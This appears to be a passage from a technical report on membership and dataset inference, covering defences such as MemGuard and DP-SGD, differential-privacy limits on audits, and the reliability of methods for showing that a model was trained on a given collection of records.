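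For hospital records, the label-only attack flips random entries, such as whether a particular diagnosis is present, and checks whether the model still predicts the same procedure. With 10,000 queries per record, Choquette-Choo and colleagues reached an accuracy of 80.3% on the Texas data, with or without the MemGuard defence. MemGuard reduced the accuracy of an ordinary confidence-based attack from 84.0% to 50.0%. On shopping records, the label-only attack was 87.4% accurate against MemGuard. For images, about 2,500 queries per image, at a cost of roughly $0.25, were enough to match the best confidence-based attack.

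MemGuard had therefore disguised the confidence scores, the most convenient evidence of membership, without removing the underlying leak. However, these figures overstate how well the attacks would work in an audit, because the target models were heavily overfitted and the experiments measured average accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. *OSLO* (2024), a later paper, notes that existing label-only attacks typically needed many queries and struggled to reach a high TPR at a low FPR. The results also concern classifiers, and the prompt-only attacks that Shi and colleagues tried on language models failed.

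### Training against overfitting

A developer can also narrow the difference between members and non-members during training. Adversarial regularisation, which Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) introduced in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, trains the model against an attacker. In each round, an attack classifier $h$ learns to distinguish the model's predictions on its training records from its predictions on a separate reference set. The model $f$ then takes a step that lowers both its own loss and the attack's success. The two pursue opposite goals:

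$$\min_f \Big( L(f) + \lambda \max_h G_f(h) \Big).$$

Here $L(f)$ is the model's average loss on its training data, $G_f(h)$ measures how well the attack does, and $\lambda$ is the weight the developer gives to privacy.

On shopping records, the defence lowered attack accuracy from 67.6% to 51.6% and the model's accuracy on new shoppers from 80.1% to 76.5%. Nasr and colleagues also tried L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on large parameters, but reaching similar privacy required a penalty so strong that the model's accuracy fell to 32.1%.

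Nasr and colleagues argue that at the ideal solution even the best attack can only guess. The argument assumes that both networks can learn whatever is needed, and actual training fell short of that solution. Song and Mittal's threshold attacks reached 59.5% accuracy against the defended shopping model. They found that the defence gave no more protection than early stopping, which means keeping a version of the model from before training has finished. Attack accuracy was 59.2% against an ordinary model stopped at about the same test accuracy.

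Data augmentation, in which the developer trains on altered copies of each example, can weaken some attacks and strengthen others. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained image classifiers on 2,500 pictures, with and without copies shifted by up to five pixels. Adding the shifted copies raised accuracy on new pictures from 49.7% to 58.7%, reduced overfitting and weakened attacks based on confidence. But it strengthened an attack that queried the model with shifted copies, because the model had learned to recognise those copies too. This attack did better against the model trained with augmentation than the confidence-based attack did against the model trained without it. An auditor who knows how a developer usually augments images could use the same attack.

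Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared training methods and found that only very strong L2 regularisation and differentially private training consistently reduced membership inference. Both considerably lowered the accuracy of models trained from scratch.

### Exposed records behind a good average

An average can make a defence look better than it is for the people most at risk. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with an absurd algorithm that reveals only whether one particular person is in the training set. In an evaluation on 50,000 records, an attack's TPR could exceed its FPR by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the algorithm would appear almost perfectly private even though that person has no privacy.

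The same problem occurs in a milder form in real models. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the exposure of each image separately. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA identified about 4% of members on average, but the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

Training thousands of models for every defence would take too much computation, so Aerni and colleagues inserted 500 canaries, examples designed to be as vulnerable as the most exposed real ones. They tested five defences that offer no formal guarantee, adapting the attack to each. True-positive rates were from 2 to more than 50 times higher on the canaries than on ordinary images.

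The defence that had looked best on average trains one model on the private images, then uses it to train a second model on synthetic images. The developer releases only the second model, which has never processed a real image. The attack still identified 72.2% of mislabelled canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Another defence, HAMP, scrambles the confidence scores but preserves the order of the classes. Against it, a label-only attack using just 18 altered copies of each image found nearly three times as many members as standard LiRA.

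An unusual record may therefore remain detectable under a defence that hides typical ones. But the hospital should not expect rates like these, because Aerni and colleagues could train 63 reference models with the target's own method on almost the same data, and they deliberately mislabelled many of their canaries.

### Differentially private training

The defences described so far were built to resist particular attacks or to reduce overfitting. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, and so covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so the same dataset can produce many different models. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

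$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A small epsilon means adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any result. Delta allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails, and developers should set it below one divided by the number of records.

The standard method for neural networks is DP-SGD, from Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. It modifies ordinary training, which computes a gradient at each step, the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the loss. DP-SGD has the following steps:

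1. Draw a random batch of records and compute a separate gradient for each.
2. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit $C$, scale it down to $C$. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.
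4. Record the privacy cost of the step. After training, compute the total epsilon for the chosen delta.

Clipping prevents any record, however unusual, from moving the sum by more than $C$, and the noise then obscures a movement of that size. The privacy loss must be added up across steps because a model may process each record many times. Abadi and colleagues give an example with batches of 1% of the data, $\sigma = 4$, a delta of 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, or about 100 passes through the data. The best earlier method of adding up the loss gave an epsilon of 9.34, while their moments accountant gave 1.26 for the same training.

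A better calculation of epsilon does not make a model more private, as Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) stress in *That which we call private*. They trained a simple classifier on shopping records and computed an epsilon of 8,421 by the crudest method and 10 by a refined one. A membership attack on this same model had a TPR of 7.8% at an FPR of 5%. An auditor who hears that a developer trained with a given epsilon should therefore ask how the developer calculated it.

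The protection can greatly reduce accuracy. In the same experiments, the classifier kept 71% of the unprotected model's training accuracy at an epsilon of 10, but only 14% at an epsilon of 1. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that results depend heavily on the clipping limit, the noise and other settings, and that DP-SGD can amplify existing biases. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that combining the protection with a model already trained on public data reduced leakage with only a small loss of accuracy.

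Weak versions of DP-SGD can still protect against membership inference. Aerni and colleagues tuned it for accuracy and ended up with an epsilon above 3,000 in one model and above 100 million in another, values at which the formal guarantee is worthless. The attack's true-positive rate against the model with the larger epsilon was still at least 5.5 times lower than against the other defences at similar accuracy. However, when DP-SGD was tuned to reach about 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, it no longer protected the most exposed records well.

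Developers of large models rarely train this way. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein et al., 2026) attributes this to the loss of accuracy and the cost of rebuilding existing data pipelines.

### The limit on a test of one record

The definition of differential privacy leads directly to a limit on audits. Let $S$ be the set of models for which a test says "used". The probability that training with the disputed record produces such a model is the TPR, and the probability that training without it does so is the FPR. Substituting these into the definition gives the bound that Erlingsson and colleagues state:

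$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{FPR} + \delta.$$

If delta is negligible, an epsilon of 1 limits the TPR to about 2.7% at an FPR of 1%. No test can exceed this limit, even if the auditor has white-box access, thousands of reference models and any amount of outside information about the other records.

A positive result is also weak evidence, because it raises the odds that the vendor used the record by a factor of at most 2.7. A hospital that had put the chance of use at 50% would raise it to at most 73%. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because at least 97.3% of the records that the vendor did use would also test negative.

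The bound weakens quickly as epsilon grows. It allows a TPR of 7.4% at an epsilon of 2, 54.6% at 4, and a nearly perfect test at 8. At a high epsilon, the guarantee no longer rules out such a test, but this does not mean that one exists, as the 7.8% in the shopping experiment shows.

An auditor can use the same inequality to check a developer's privacy claim. Niu and colleagues detected 53% of members in medical fine-tuning data at an FPR of 1%. If delta is negligible, the model's epsilon must be at least $\ln 53$, or about 4. A developer that claimed an epsilon of 1 for such a model would be wrong, as long as the members and non-members in the test were otherwise comparable.

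Checks of this kind usually require choosing at random which records enter training, which only the developer can do. Cebere and colleagues propose a method for models already released, which compares records known to be in the training set with records known to be outside it. Because the two groups may differ in date or style, the method estimates how well one can tell them apart without the model and corrects for that difference. On an image classifier and a small language model, the corrected method still detected some leakage. A data owner would need to know for certain that some records were in the training set, such as old Wikipedia pages, but these need not be the disputed records.

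### Protection and proof

If a vendor trains a model on a patient's record without permission, the patient may want to keep anyone from learning from the model that the record was in the training set, but also to be able to prove that it was. Differential privacy with a small epsilon keeps the record's use private, but almost rules out proving it with evidence from the model.

How much the patient loses depends on the complaint. If the patient fears exposure, the guarantee removes most of the harm, since the vendor would probably have built much the same model without the record. The guarantee does not address a complaint about consent or a broken contract, because the vendor still copied and processed the record, and the records of many patients together may have made the product possible.

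Altering confidence scores serves the patient less well than differential privacy does. It defeats the tests that an auditor with ordinary access would try first, but the information remains in the model, and someone who can make thousands of queries per record may still extract it. Differential privacy limits the auditor and the attacker equally, whereas altering the scores mainly limits whichever of them has fewer resources.

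Using these defences is not evidence of misuse. Early stopping and augmentation are routine ways to improve a model, and a hospital that shares records would normally want the vendor to protect them. The bound also limits only what anyone can infer from the model, so contracts, access logs and the developer's own records of its training data can still show whether the data was misused.

### Groups of records

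The hospital is in a better position than a single patient, because the guarantee weakens when a dispute covers several records. Start with the training set without the disputed records and add them one at a time. Each addition can multiply the probability of a positive test by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and add $\delta$. After $k$ records,

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{k\varepsilon}\times\text{FPR} + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

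The TPR is now the probability of detecting that the developer used the whole group, compared with having used none of it. Once the right-hand side passes 100%, a second limit takes over. It comes from applying the definition to negative results and, with a negligible delta, equals $1 - e^{-k\varepsilon}(1-\text{FPR})$. Together the two limits give these ceilings at an FPR of 1%:

| Records in the group | Highest possible TPR, epsilon 1 | Highest possible TPR, epsilon 0.1 |
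|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.6% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 2.7% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

With an epsilon of 1, the guarantee no longer rules out a strong test on five or more records. For a hospital with 10,000 notes, even an epsilon of 0.01 would not rule one out.

This also affects patients' privacy. Abadi and colleagues define their guarantee for a single training example, but one patient may contribute many. If the training set contains five notes about one person, an epsilon of 1 per note guarantees that person only an epsilon of 5. A developer can avoid this by defining the guarantee per patient, so that $D$ and $D'$ differ by all of one person's data. The limit of 2.7% then applies to all of the patient's notes together.

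The figures in the table are upper limits, and a real test may fall well below them. Gaussian differential privacy, a variant that Cebere and colleagues also use, gives limits that change more gradually. It compares the auditor's task to telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means at most $\mu$ apart. If $\mu$ is 0.5 for each record, the best possible test of one record has a TPR of 3.4% at an FPR of 1%. If five records all shift the mean in the same direction, the difference grows to 2.5 and the TPR to 57%. With ten such records, the TPR exceeds 99%.

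Ordinary clinical notes differ from one another, so their effects on the model partly point in different directions and add up more slowly. A mark that the owner repeats across many records affects the model more consistently. This may be why the fixed-label backdoor marks that Du and colleagues tested survived differentially private training.

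## Dataset inference: pooling weak signals over a whole collection

A hospital that suspects a vendor of training a model on 10,000 of its notes can use dataset inference to test whether the model fits those notes as a group better than comparable notes the vendor never had. Pooling the notes can detect training even when the signal from each one is far too weak to classify it. The test can't settle whether a particular patient's record was in the training set, but the hospital may not need to prove that.

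### Why many weak signals make a strong one

Suppose that training on a note raises its membership score by $\delta$ standard deviations on average, where the standard deviation measures how much scores vary from note to note. The auditor scores $n$ suspect notes and $n$ held-out notes and compares the two averages. Chance variation in the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, so the expected test statistic is

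$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2/n}} = \delta\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}.$$

Let $\delta$ be 0.05. This shift is almost useless for a single note. The AUC is 0.51, and a threshold with an FPR of 1% finds 1.1% of members. With 1,000 notes per side, $z$ is about 1.1, which could easily be chance (a p-value of 0.13). With 10,000 per side, $z$ is about 3.5 and the p-value is 0.0002. A test with an FPR of 1% would detect the use 11% of the time with 1,000 notes per side and 89% of the time with 10,000.

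Because $z$ grows with the square root of $n$, halving the shift means the auditor needs four times as many records. The average shift shrinks when a developer trains on only part of a collection. If the vendor trained on 30% of the notes, the shift falls to 0.015, and the hospital needs about 11 times as many notes for the same $z$. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) makes an exception for developers who trained on fewer than half of the samples, arguing that dataset inference does not suit such cases.

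The calculation assumes that the scores are independent and that, without training, both sets would have the same average. The second assumption is more dangerous because a larger sample makes any difference between the sets more statistically significant, whatever its cause. If the held-out notes score 0.05 standard deviations lower only because different doctors wrote them, 10,000 notes per side will produce a $z$ of 3.5 even if the vendor did not train on the notes.

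### Distance from the decision boundary

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, introduced the method for image classifiers to help a company show that a rival had stolen its model or data. They reasoned that a copied model must contain information from the original's training set, however the rival made the copy. To detect that information, they used the tendency of training examples to lie far from the decision boundary, which label-only membership attacks also rely on.

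They analysed a simple linear classifier whose inputs have a few informative features and many that are pure noise. Training on an example makes the classifier fit some of that example's noise, which moves the example further from the decision boundary. But the classifier also fits the noise of every other example, and in a large training set this hides the effect of any one. The accuracy of membership inference therefore falls towards 50% as the training set grows. Dataset inference averages over the whole training set, so the random effects largely cancel, and its accuracy does not depend on the set's size. In their example, with 50,000 training examples and 900 noise features, membership inference barely beats guessing, while dataset inference is almost never wrong.

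Real networks have no such formula, so the auditor has to measure the distances. One version needs only predicted labels:

1. Start from an image and move in a random direction, one step at a time, until the predicted label changes. Record the distance.
2. Repeat in other random directions. The experiments used 30 per image.
3. On the owner's own model, train a small network to tell the distances of private training images from those of public images.
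4. Measure the same distances on the suspect model, convert them to scores with this network, and compare the private and public images with a t-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ by more than chance.

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, ten private images gave p-values of about 0.01 or lower for all six kinds of theft that Maini and colleagues tried. A model trained independently on other data had a p-value of 0.675. In most cases, fewer than 50 images were enough for a false positive rate of 1%. Testing 100 images took fewer than 30,000 queries.

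A positive result does not show whether the developer trained on the owner's data or copied a model that did. Some of the six thieves trained on the private images, but others never had the images and only copied the answers of a model trained on them. A hospital that had released its own diagnostic model could therefore get a positive result against a vendor that imitated the model without ever seeing the hospital's records.

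### Language models: learning which scores to use

A language model has no comparable boundary between a few classes. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, replaced the distances with 52 membership scores, many of them overlapping. They include the loss, Min-K%, the zlib score, comparisons with other models, and comparisons with altered copies of the text, such as copies with typing errors. No single score worked on all 20 parts of the Pile, the public corpus behind the Pythia models, so the procedure learns which ones to use:

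1. The data owner supplies a suspect set and a held-out set from the same distribution. The auditor divides each into parts A and B.
2. The auditor computes all 52 scores for the A parts and fits a linear model that predicts which set a text comes from. Scores that separate the two sets receive large weights.
3. The auditor applies these weights to the B parts, which gives one number per text.
4. A one-sided t-test compares the two averages.

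With 52 scores, some will separate the A parts by luck. That luck does not carry over to the B parts, so they provide a fresh test.

Maini and colleagues ran the procedure on ten random divisions of the data and combined the p-values with the formula

$$p = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i).$$

Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, so an auditor does not gain significance merely by repeating the test.

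With 1,000 texts per set, the p-value for Pythia-12B was below 0.1 for every part of the Pile and often below $10^{-30}$. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts. Auditing was easier for larger models and for models trained on data that still contained duplicates.

The experiment produced no false positives when comparing two sets of non-members, but this check covered only 20 comparisons, with only 500 texts per set. A test with a true FPR of 10% would produce no false positives in 20 independent comparisons about 12% of the time. The threshold of 0.1 is also too loose for an accusation, although many of the positive results would have passed a much stricter one.

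The auditor needs the model's loss on each text. Maini and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, could obtain these losses and run the test. Their test also requires a held-out set that only the owner has seen, such as a writer's unpublished drafts. A hospital could build a better held-out set by randomly choosing notes to withhold before it shares the rest.

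Researchers have since applied the same approach to image generators, so the collection being tested can be an artist's pictures instead of a writer's manuscripts. CDI (Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) tests diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. Another 2025 method covers generators that predict an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. According to *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025), both methods use a linear model to combine membership scores designed for their kind of generator.

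Encoders turn an input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other programs to use, rather than producing pictures or text. Many learn by filling in hidden parts of images or sentences. *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) audits such encoders using only their embeddings. The auditor trains a small network on part of the disputed dataset to reconstruct the embeddings of hidden parts. If the developer used the dataset, the reconstruction should work better on the rest of the dataset than on the owner's private data. The test gave p-values well below 0.05 for ten image encoders and four text encoders that had trained on the disputed data. It still depends on private data that resemble the disputed set.

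### Synthetic held-out text

Most data owners have not set aside a held-out set, and using one assembled later can produce a wrong result. Zhao and colleagues showed this by shuffling a single blogger's posts into three groups. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on the first group for one epoch, then ran dataset inference on the second, with the third as the held-out set. The test wrongly indicated every time that the model had been trained on the second group, with a p-value of 0.002 for five snippets per post and below 0.001 for ten or more.

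They attribute the error to the posts' different topics, which gave the groups different vocabularies despite the shuffling. A t-test also treats every snippet as independent, although snippets from the same post resemble each other. If the scores of 25 snippets from one post have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of their average is $1 + 24 \times 0.2 = 5.8$ times what the test assumes, and a nominal FPR of 5% becomes about 25%. A hospital with many notes per patient has the same problem and should treat each patient, rather than each note, as one unit of evidence.

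Zhao and colleagues generate the held-out set instead. Paraphrases by GPT-4 did not work because words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" made them easy to recognize, and a small classifier distinguished them from the originals with an AUC of 0.99. The method therefore trains a generator on some of the owner's texts and uses it to complete the openings of others. The real endings form the suspect set, and the generated endings form the held-out set.

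Some difference between real and generated text always remains, so the auditor trains two classifiers to distinguish them. One uses only the text, while the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the second is significantly better, the scores must contain information that the text-only classifier did not have, and the method takes this as evidence that the model was trained on the real text. But if the text-only classifier misses a difference in style that affects the membership scores, the test can give a false positive.

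### Whether more context still helps

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir et al., 2025) introduces CoDeC, a method that needs no held-out set. A language model usually predicts a hospital note better if another note from the same hospital comes before it, because the earlier note shows the format and vocabulary. A model already trained on these notes gains little from the earlier note and may even do worse, because that note interferes with what the model has memorised.

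For each text $x$, the auditor puts another text $c$ from the same dataset in front and computes the change in average log-probability per token:

$$\Delta(x) = \log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x).$$

The score is the share of texts for which $\Delta(x)$ is negative. If the extra note makes 900 of 1,000 notes less probable, the score is 90%.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models whose training data are public. With one score per dataset, CoDeC separated datasets in the training corpora from datasets published later with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.896 for the zlib score. About 100 texts were enough for a stable CoDeC score. Fine-tuning a model on a dataset raised that dataset's score above 90%. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, so the suggested warning level is 80%.

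Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not prove that the developer used the dataset, because training on closely related data also raises the score. When they fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, it also scored high on MMLU questions it had not trained on. A vendor's model that was lawfully trained on another hospital's notes in the same format might score high too. The method also gives no p-value for the claim that matters in a dispute, since the 80% level is a rule of thumb drawn from other datasets.

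### Working from output alone

CoDeC requires token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, use the same effect of context but need only the token that the model predicts:

1. For each document, the auditor picks the three most similar documents in the collection and uses the beginning of each as context.
2. At a chosen position, the auditor gives the model the true text up to that point and asks for the next token, once with the context and once without.
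3. The auditor notes whether the context corrected a wrong prediction or spoiled a right one.
4. The score is the share of these changes that were for the worse.

In one patent from Pythia's training data, the context corrected two predictions and turned eleven correct ones wrong, giving a score of 0.85. In a patent from 2025, it corrected ten and turned one wrong, giving a score of 0.09.

Context changes the prediction at only about one position in ten, so most queries at random positions would be wasted. Lau and colleagues choose positions where the preceding words also occur in the context. With 16 positions per document and 100 documents, an audit takes at most 3,200 queries.

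On 11 models with known training data, the AUC across datasets was 0.952. With thresholds set for about 5% false alarms, the method detected 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. Six of the nine false alarms involved the same collection of 2025 patents. CoDeC detected 110 at the same false-alarm rate, while the best earlier output-only method detected 51. For single documents, the AUC fell to 0.780.

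The unseen datasets in this experiment were mostly newer than the seen ones. A classifier using only the datasets' text could tell the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.718, so some of the 0.952 might reflect differences between the datasets. To control for this, Lau and colleagues fine-tuned 14 models for one epoch on randomly chosen subsets of 16 newer datasets. The method's AUC was 0.858, and it detected 68% of seen datasets at an FPR of 5%. CoDeC did better, with an AUC of 0.951 and 80% of seen datasets detected. The output-only signal is therefore real, but probably weaker than the main result implies.

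The method worked poorly on commercial models. It needs a service that lets the auditor write the beginning of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow for newer models. Even where this was allowed, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered as an assistant instead of continuing the document, and the scores mostly measured this behavior. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models continued the text, but texts that were very probably in their training data scored about the same as texts from 2026. A more capable model predicts more tokens correctly without help, so context has fewer errors to correct.

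An auditor with fine-tuning access to the suspect model can also fine-tune it on part of the disputed dataset and measure how much its output on the rest changes. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) found that the change was significantly larger when the dataset had been in the original training data.

### From a collection to a list of documents

A publisher cannot tell from a positive result for a collection which books to name in a complaint. Niu and colleagues extend the test that the hospital used earlier to get a p-value for a single record. Their framework combines the passages of a long document into one result, tests a collection, and then lists the documents most likely to be members.

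It begins by cutting each document into chunks. For each chunk, a statistical model trained on documents known to be members or non-members combines several membership scores into one. The auditor ranks this number among those of non-member chunks to get a chunk p-value $p_j$. The score of a document with $J$ chunks is the average of the transformed p-values:

$$T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\cot(\pi p_j).$$

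This is the Cauchy combination. The cotangent is zero for a p-value of 0.5 and very large for a tiny one, so a few passages with very small p-values can outweigh many uninformative ones. Take a document of eight chunks, one with a p-value of 0.001 and seven with 0.5. The first chunk contributes 318 and the others contribute zero, so the score, which is their average, is about 40. If the chunks were independent, a score at least this high would have a probability of 0.008 under the null hypothesis. The plain average of the eight p-values is 0.44, which would not look unusual.

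Chunks of one document are not independent, so instead of relying on that calculation, the auditor gets the document's p-value by ranking its score among the scores of whole non-member documents. With the Cauchy combination, the test identified 15.6% of scientific papers at an FPR of 1%. When Niu and colleagues averaged the chunk scores instead, it identified only 7.4%, although the AUC was about the same.

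The framework compares the full distribution of a collection's document scores with that of known non-members, so it can detect a difference even when the averages are the same. It then randomly reassigns documents between the two groups many times and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the original one.

To produce a list, the auditor has to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of non-members among the documents listed. The framework uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of all $m$ documents and finds the largest rank $r$ for which

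$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r}{m}\,q.$$

It then lists the first $r$ documents. With 100 documents and a limit $q$ of 10%, a list of ten requires the tenth-smallest p-value to be 0.01 or less. A lone document with a p-value of 0.005 would not qualify, because a value that small could easily occur by chance among 100 documents. With only 99 known non-members, no p-value can be below 0.01, so an audit of 1,000 documents at the same limit would list either no documents or at least 100.

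Niu and colleagues tested collections of 30 to 100 documents. When half of the documents were members, the results were as follows:

| Audited data | Collections detected | Members listed, at a 10% false discovery limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, pretraining | about 75% with 30 documents, 100% with 100 | under 10% |
| Synthetic educational text, fine-tuning for ten epochs | 97% to 100% | under a third |
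| Medical questions and answers, fine-tuning for two epochs | 100% | about 75% |

For scientific papers, the list contained only 11–13% of the members, even when every document was a member. A publisher could therefore have strong evidence that a developer used its journals but be able to name few of the articles used. A collection was also much harder to detect when the developer had used little of it. When 10% of the documents were members, the test detected 9–26% of the synthetic text collections.

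The error rates hold if the scores of non-members in the disputed collection are exchangeable with those of the known non-members, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. The documents may depend on one another as long as this symmetry holds, which is an advantage over the ordinary t-test. Niu and colleagues also prove that if the joint distribution is within a distance $\delta$ of one with this symmetry, each error rate rises by at most $\delta$. This bound is less useful for a large collection, because small differences in each document can add up to a large distance. In the medical data, using more long answers among the known non-members pushed the false discovery rate above 10% in collections with few members.

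### Tests on other models and datasets

Most of these results come from the researchers who designed the methods. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of the methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They mostly audited benchmarks, the sets of questions that developers use to measure a model's ability, which are small compared with pretraining corpora. Of 335 results, 201 were correct, or 60%. Adding up the results for each method gives these totals:

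| Method | Pythia models, parts of the Pile | OLMo 2, benchmarks | Medical and Polish models | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference with real held-out text | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 65 of 94 | 105 of 144 |
| Dataset inference with synthetic held-out text | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | not tested | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 46 of 94 | 71 of 144 |

Dataset inference with real held-out text did best on the Pile, where members and non-members came from the same distribution. It made no false accusations there and missed only web pages from Common Crawl. It failed on OLMo 2 because its held-out sets were the benchmarks' test questions. For all three model sizes, it wrongly flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, although the developer had trained on neither the training nor the test questions. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the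 training and test questions differ in difficulty, style or construction.

The synthetic method failed because its generator had too little training data. A classifier could tell the endings produced by a generator trained on about 2,000 documents from real ones with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, and this difference masked any sign that the documents had been used for training. Always answering "not used" would have been right 28 times out of 47, more often than the method was. When Zarzecki and colleagues used generators trained on nearly all of each part of the Pile, the AUC fell to about 0.55 and the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 of 32. The method may therefore suit a large archive better than a small collection.

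CoDeC gave high scores to both the training and test portions of every part of the Pile, so half of its answers were wrong. It can detect that a model has learned a kind of text, but it can't distinguish training samples from test samples of that kind. Its totals also count inconclusive scores as failures.

The medical results are the closest to the hospital's case. Seven medical models had trained on two public sets of exam questions. Dataset inference with real held-out text detected one set in four of the models and the other in none, with no false positives. Niu and colleagues detected every medical collection that had half its records used in training, with as few as 30 records. However, they had access to the original model, labelled examples and well-matched non-members, and a hospital's test would probably be much weaker without these.

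Zarzecki and colleagues also applied two of the methods to models from Google, Alibaba and Meta whose training data is undisclosed. The methods flagged most of the models for at least some benchmarks. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that dataset inference did not flag for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the researchers infer that Google probably did not train it on the GSM8K training questions. The positive results for MMLU and DROP are hard to interpret because the same test had wrongly flagged OLMo 2 for both.

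## Why false accusations are hard to rule out

Dataset inference wrongly flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP as part of OLMo 2's training data. Researchers could recognise the error because the developer had published that data. In most disputes the developer keeps the data secret, so the auditor needs another way to show that the test would rarely accuse an innocent party. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors can never show this when they use membership inference on ordinary data to test large proprietary models.

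### The model that nobody can train

The null hypothesis says that the disputed record was not in the training set, but it leaves open what else was. To make it precise, Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer who collects a dataset containing the record $x$ and then flips a coin. On heads the developer removes $x$ and trains on the remaining data, $D_0$. On tails the developer trains on everything. Under the null hypothesis, the model $f$ came from $D_0$. An audit computes a statistic $T(f,x)$, such as the model's loss on $x$, and makes an accusation if the result falls in a chosen region $S$. Its false positive rate is

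$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\big[T(f,x) \in S\big].$$

Here the record stays fixed, and the probability is taken over all the models that training without it could have produced. Researchers can estimate this probability for small image classifiers by training many models without the record, as LiRA does. An outsider can't do this for a commercial chatbot, because the rest of the data and the training procedure are secret. Even someone who knew both could rarely afford to train the model again.

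Auditors therefore tend to keep the model fixed and vary the record. They run the test on known non-members and count how often it wrongly flags one. Zhang and colleagues show with an invented example that this can give the wrong rate. Suppose that models trained without $x$ have a loss of 0 on it half the time and a loss of 1 otherwise, while their loss on every other non-member is always 1. An auditor who makes an accusation whenever the loss is below 0.5 will find no false positives among the other non-members, but the FPR for $x$ is 50%. A hospital might have a similar problem with a note that closely matches a textbook case, if some vendors trained on the textbook and others did not.

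Ranking a disputed record among 99 known non-members has the same weakness if the hospital picks the record for its content. If the hospital instead draws the record at random from all 100 before sharing it, the odd record has only a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen, and the error rate holds on average over the draw. Tests based on random insertions use this principle.

### Non-members from after the cutoff

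The easiest non-members to find are texts published after the model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. A newspaper could compare an old article with articles it published after the cutoff. However, the newer articles describe newer events, so the model may predict them less well than the old one even if it never trained on the old one.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how much such differences reveal. They took eight collections that researchers had used to evaluate membership attacks and tried to separate the members from the non-members without consulting any model. Some of these "blind" attacks looked only for dates, while others learned which words or characters were more common among members. On all eight collections, a blind attack beat the best published result from an attack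 that could query the model, although on three of them the margin was less than one percentage point. Four of the larger differences were:

| Collection | What gives members away | Best published TPR | Blind TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, Wikipedia articles about events | Dates and vocabulary | 43.2% at 5% FPR | 94.7% at 5% FPR |
| Scientific papers, all earlier months against one later month | Years of the works cited | 5.9% at 1% FPR | 10.6%, with no false positives |
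| LAION-MI, image captions | Characters that translation software does not produce | 2.5% at 1% FPR | 8.9% at 1% FPR |
| Project Gutenberg books | Format of the added preface | 18.8% at 1% FPR | 55.1% at 1% FPR |

Min-K% first appeared to work on the WikiMIA benchmark, whose members date from before 2017 and whose non-members date from 2023 or later. Checking only whether the latest date in a text fell before 2023 identified 52.3% of members, more than any published attack did.

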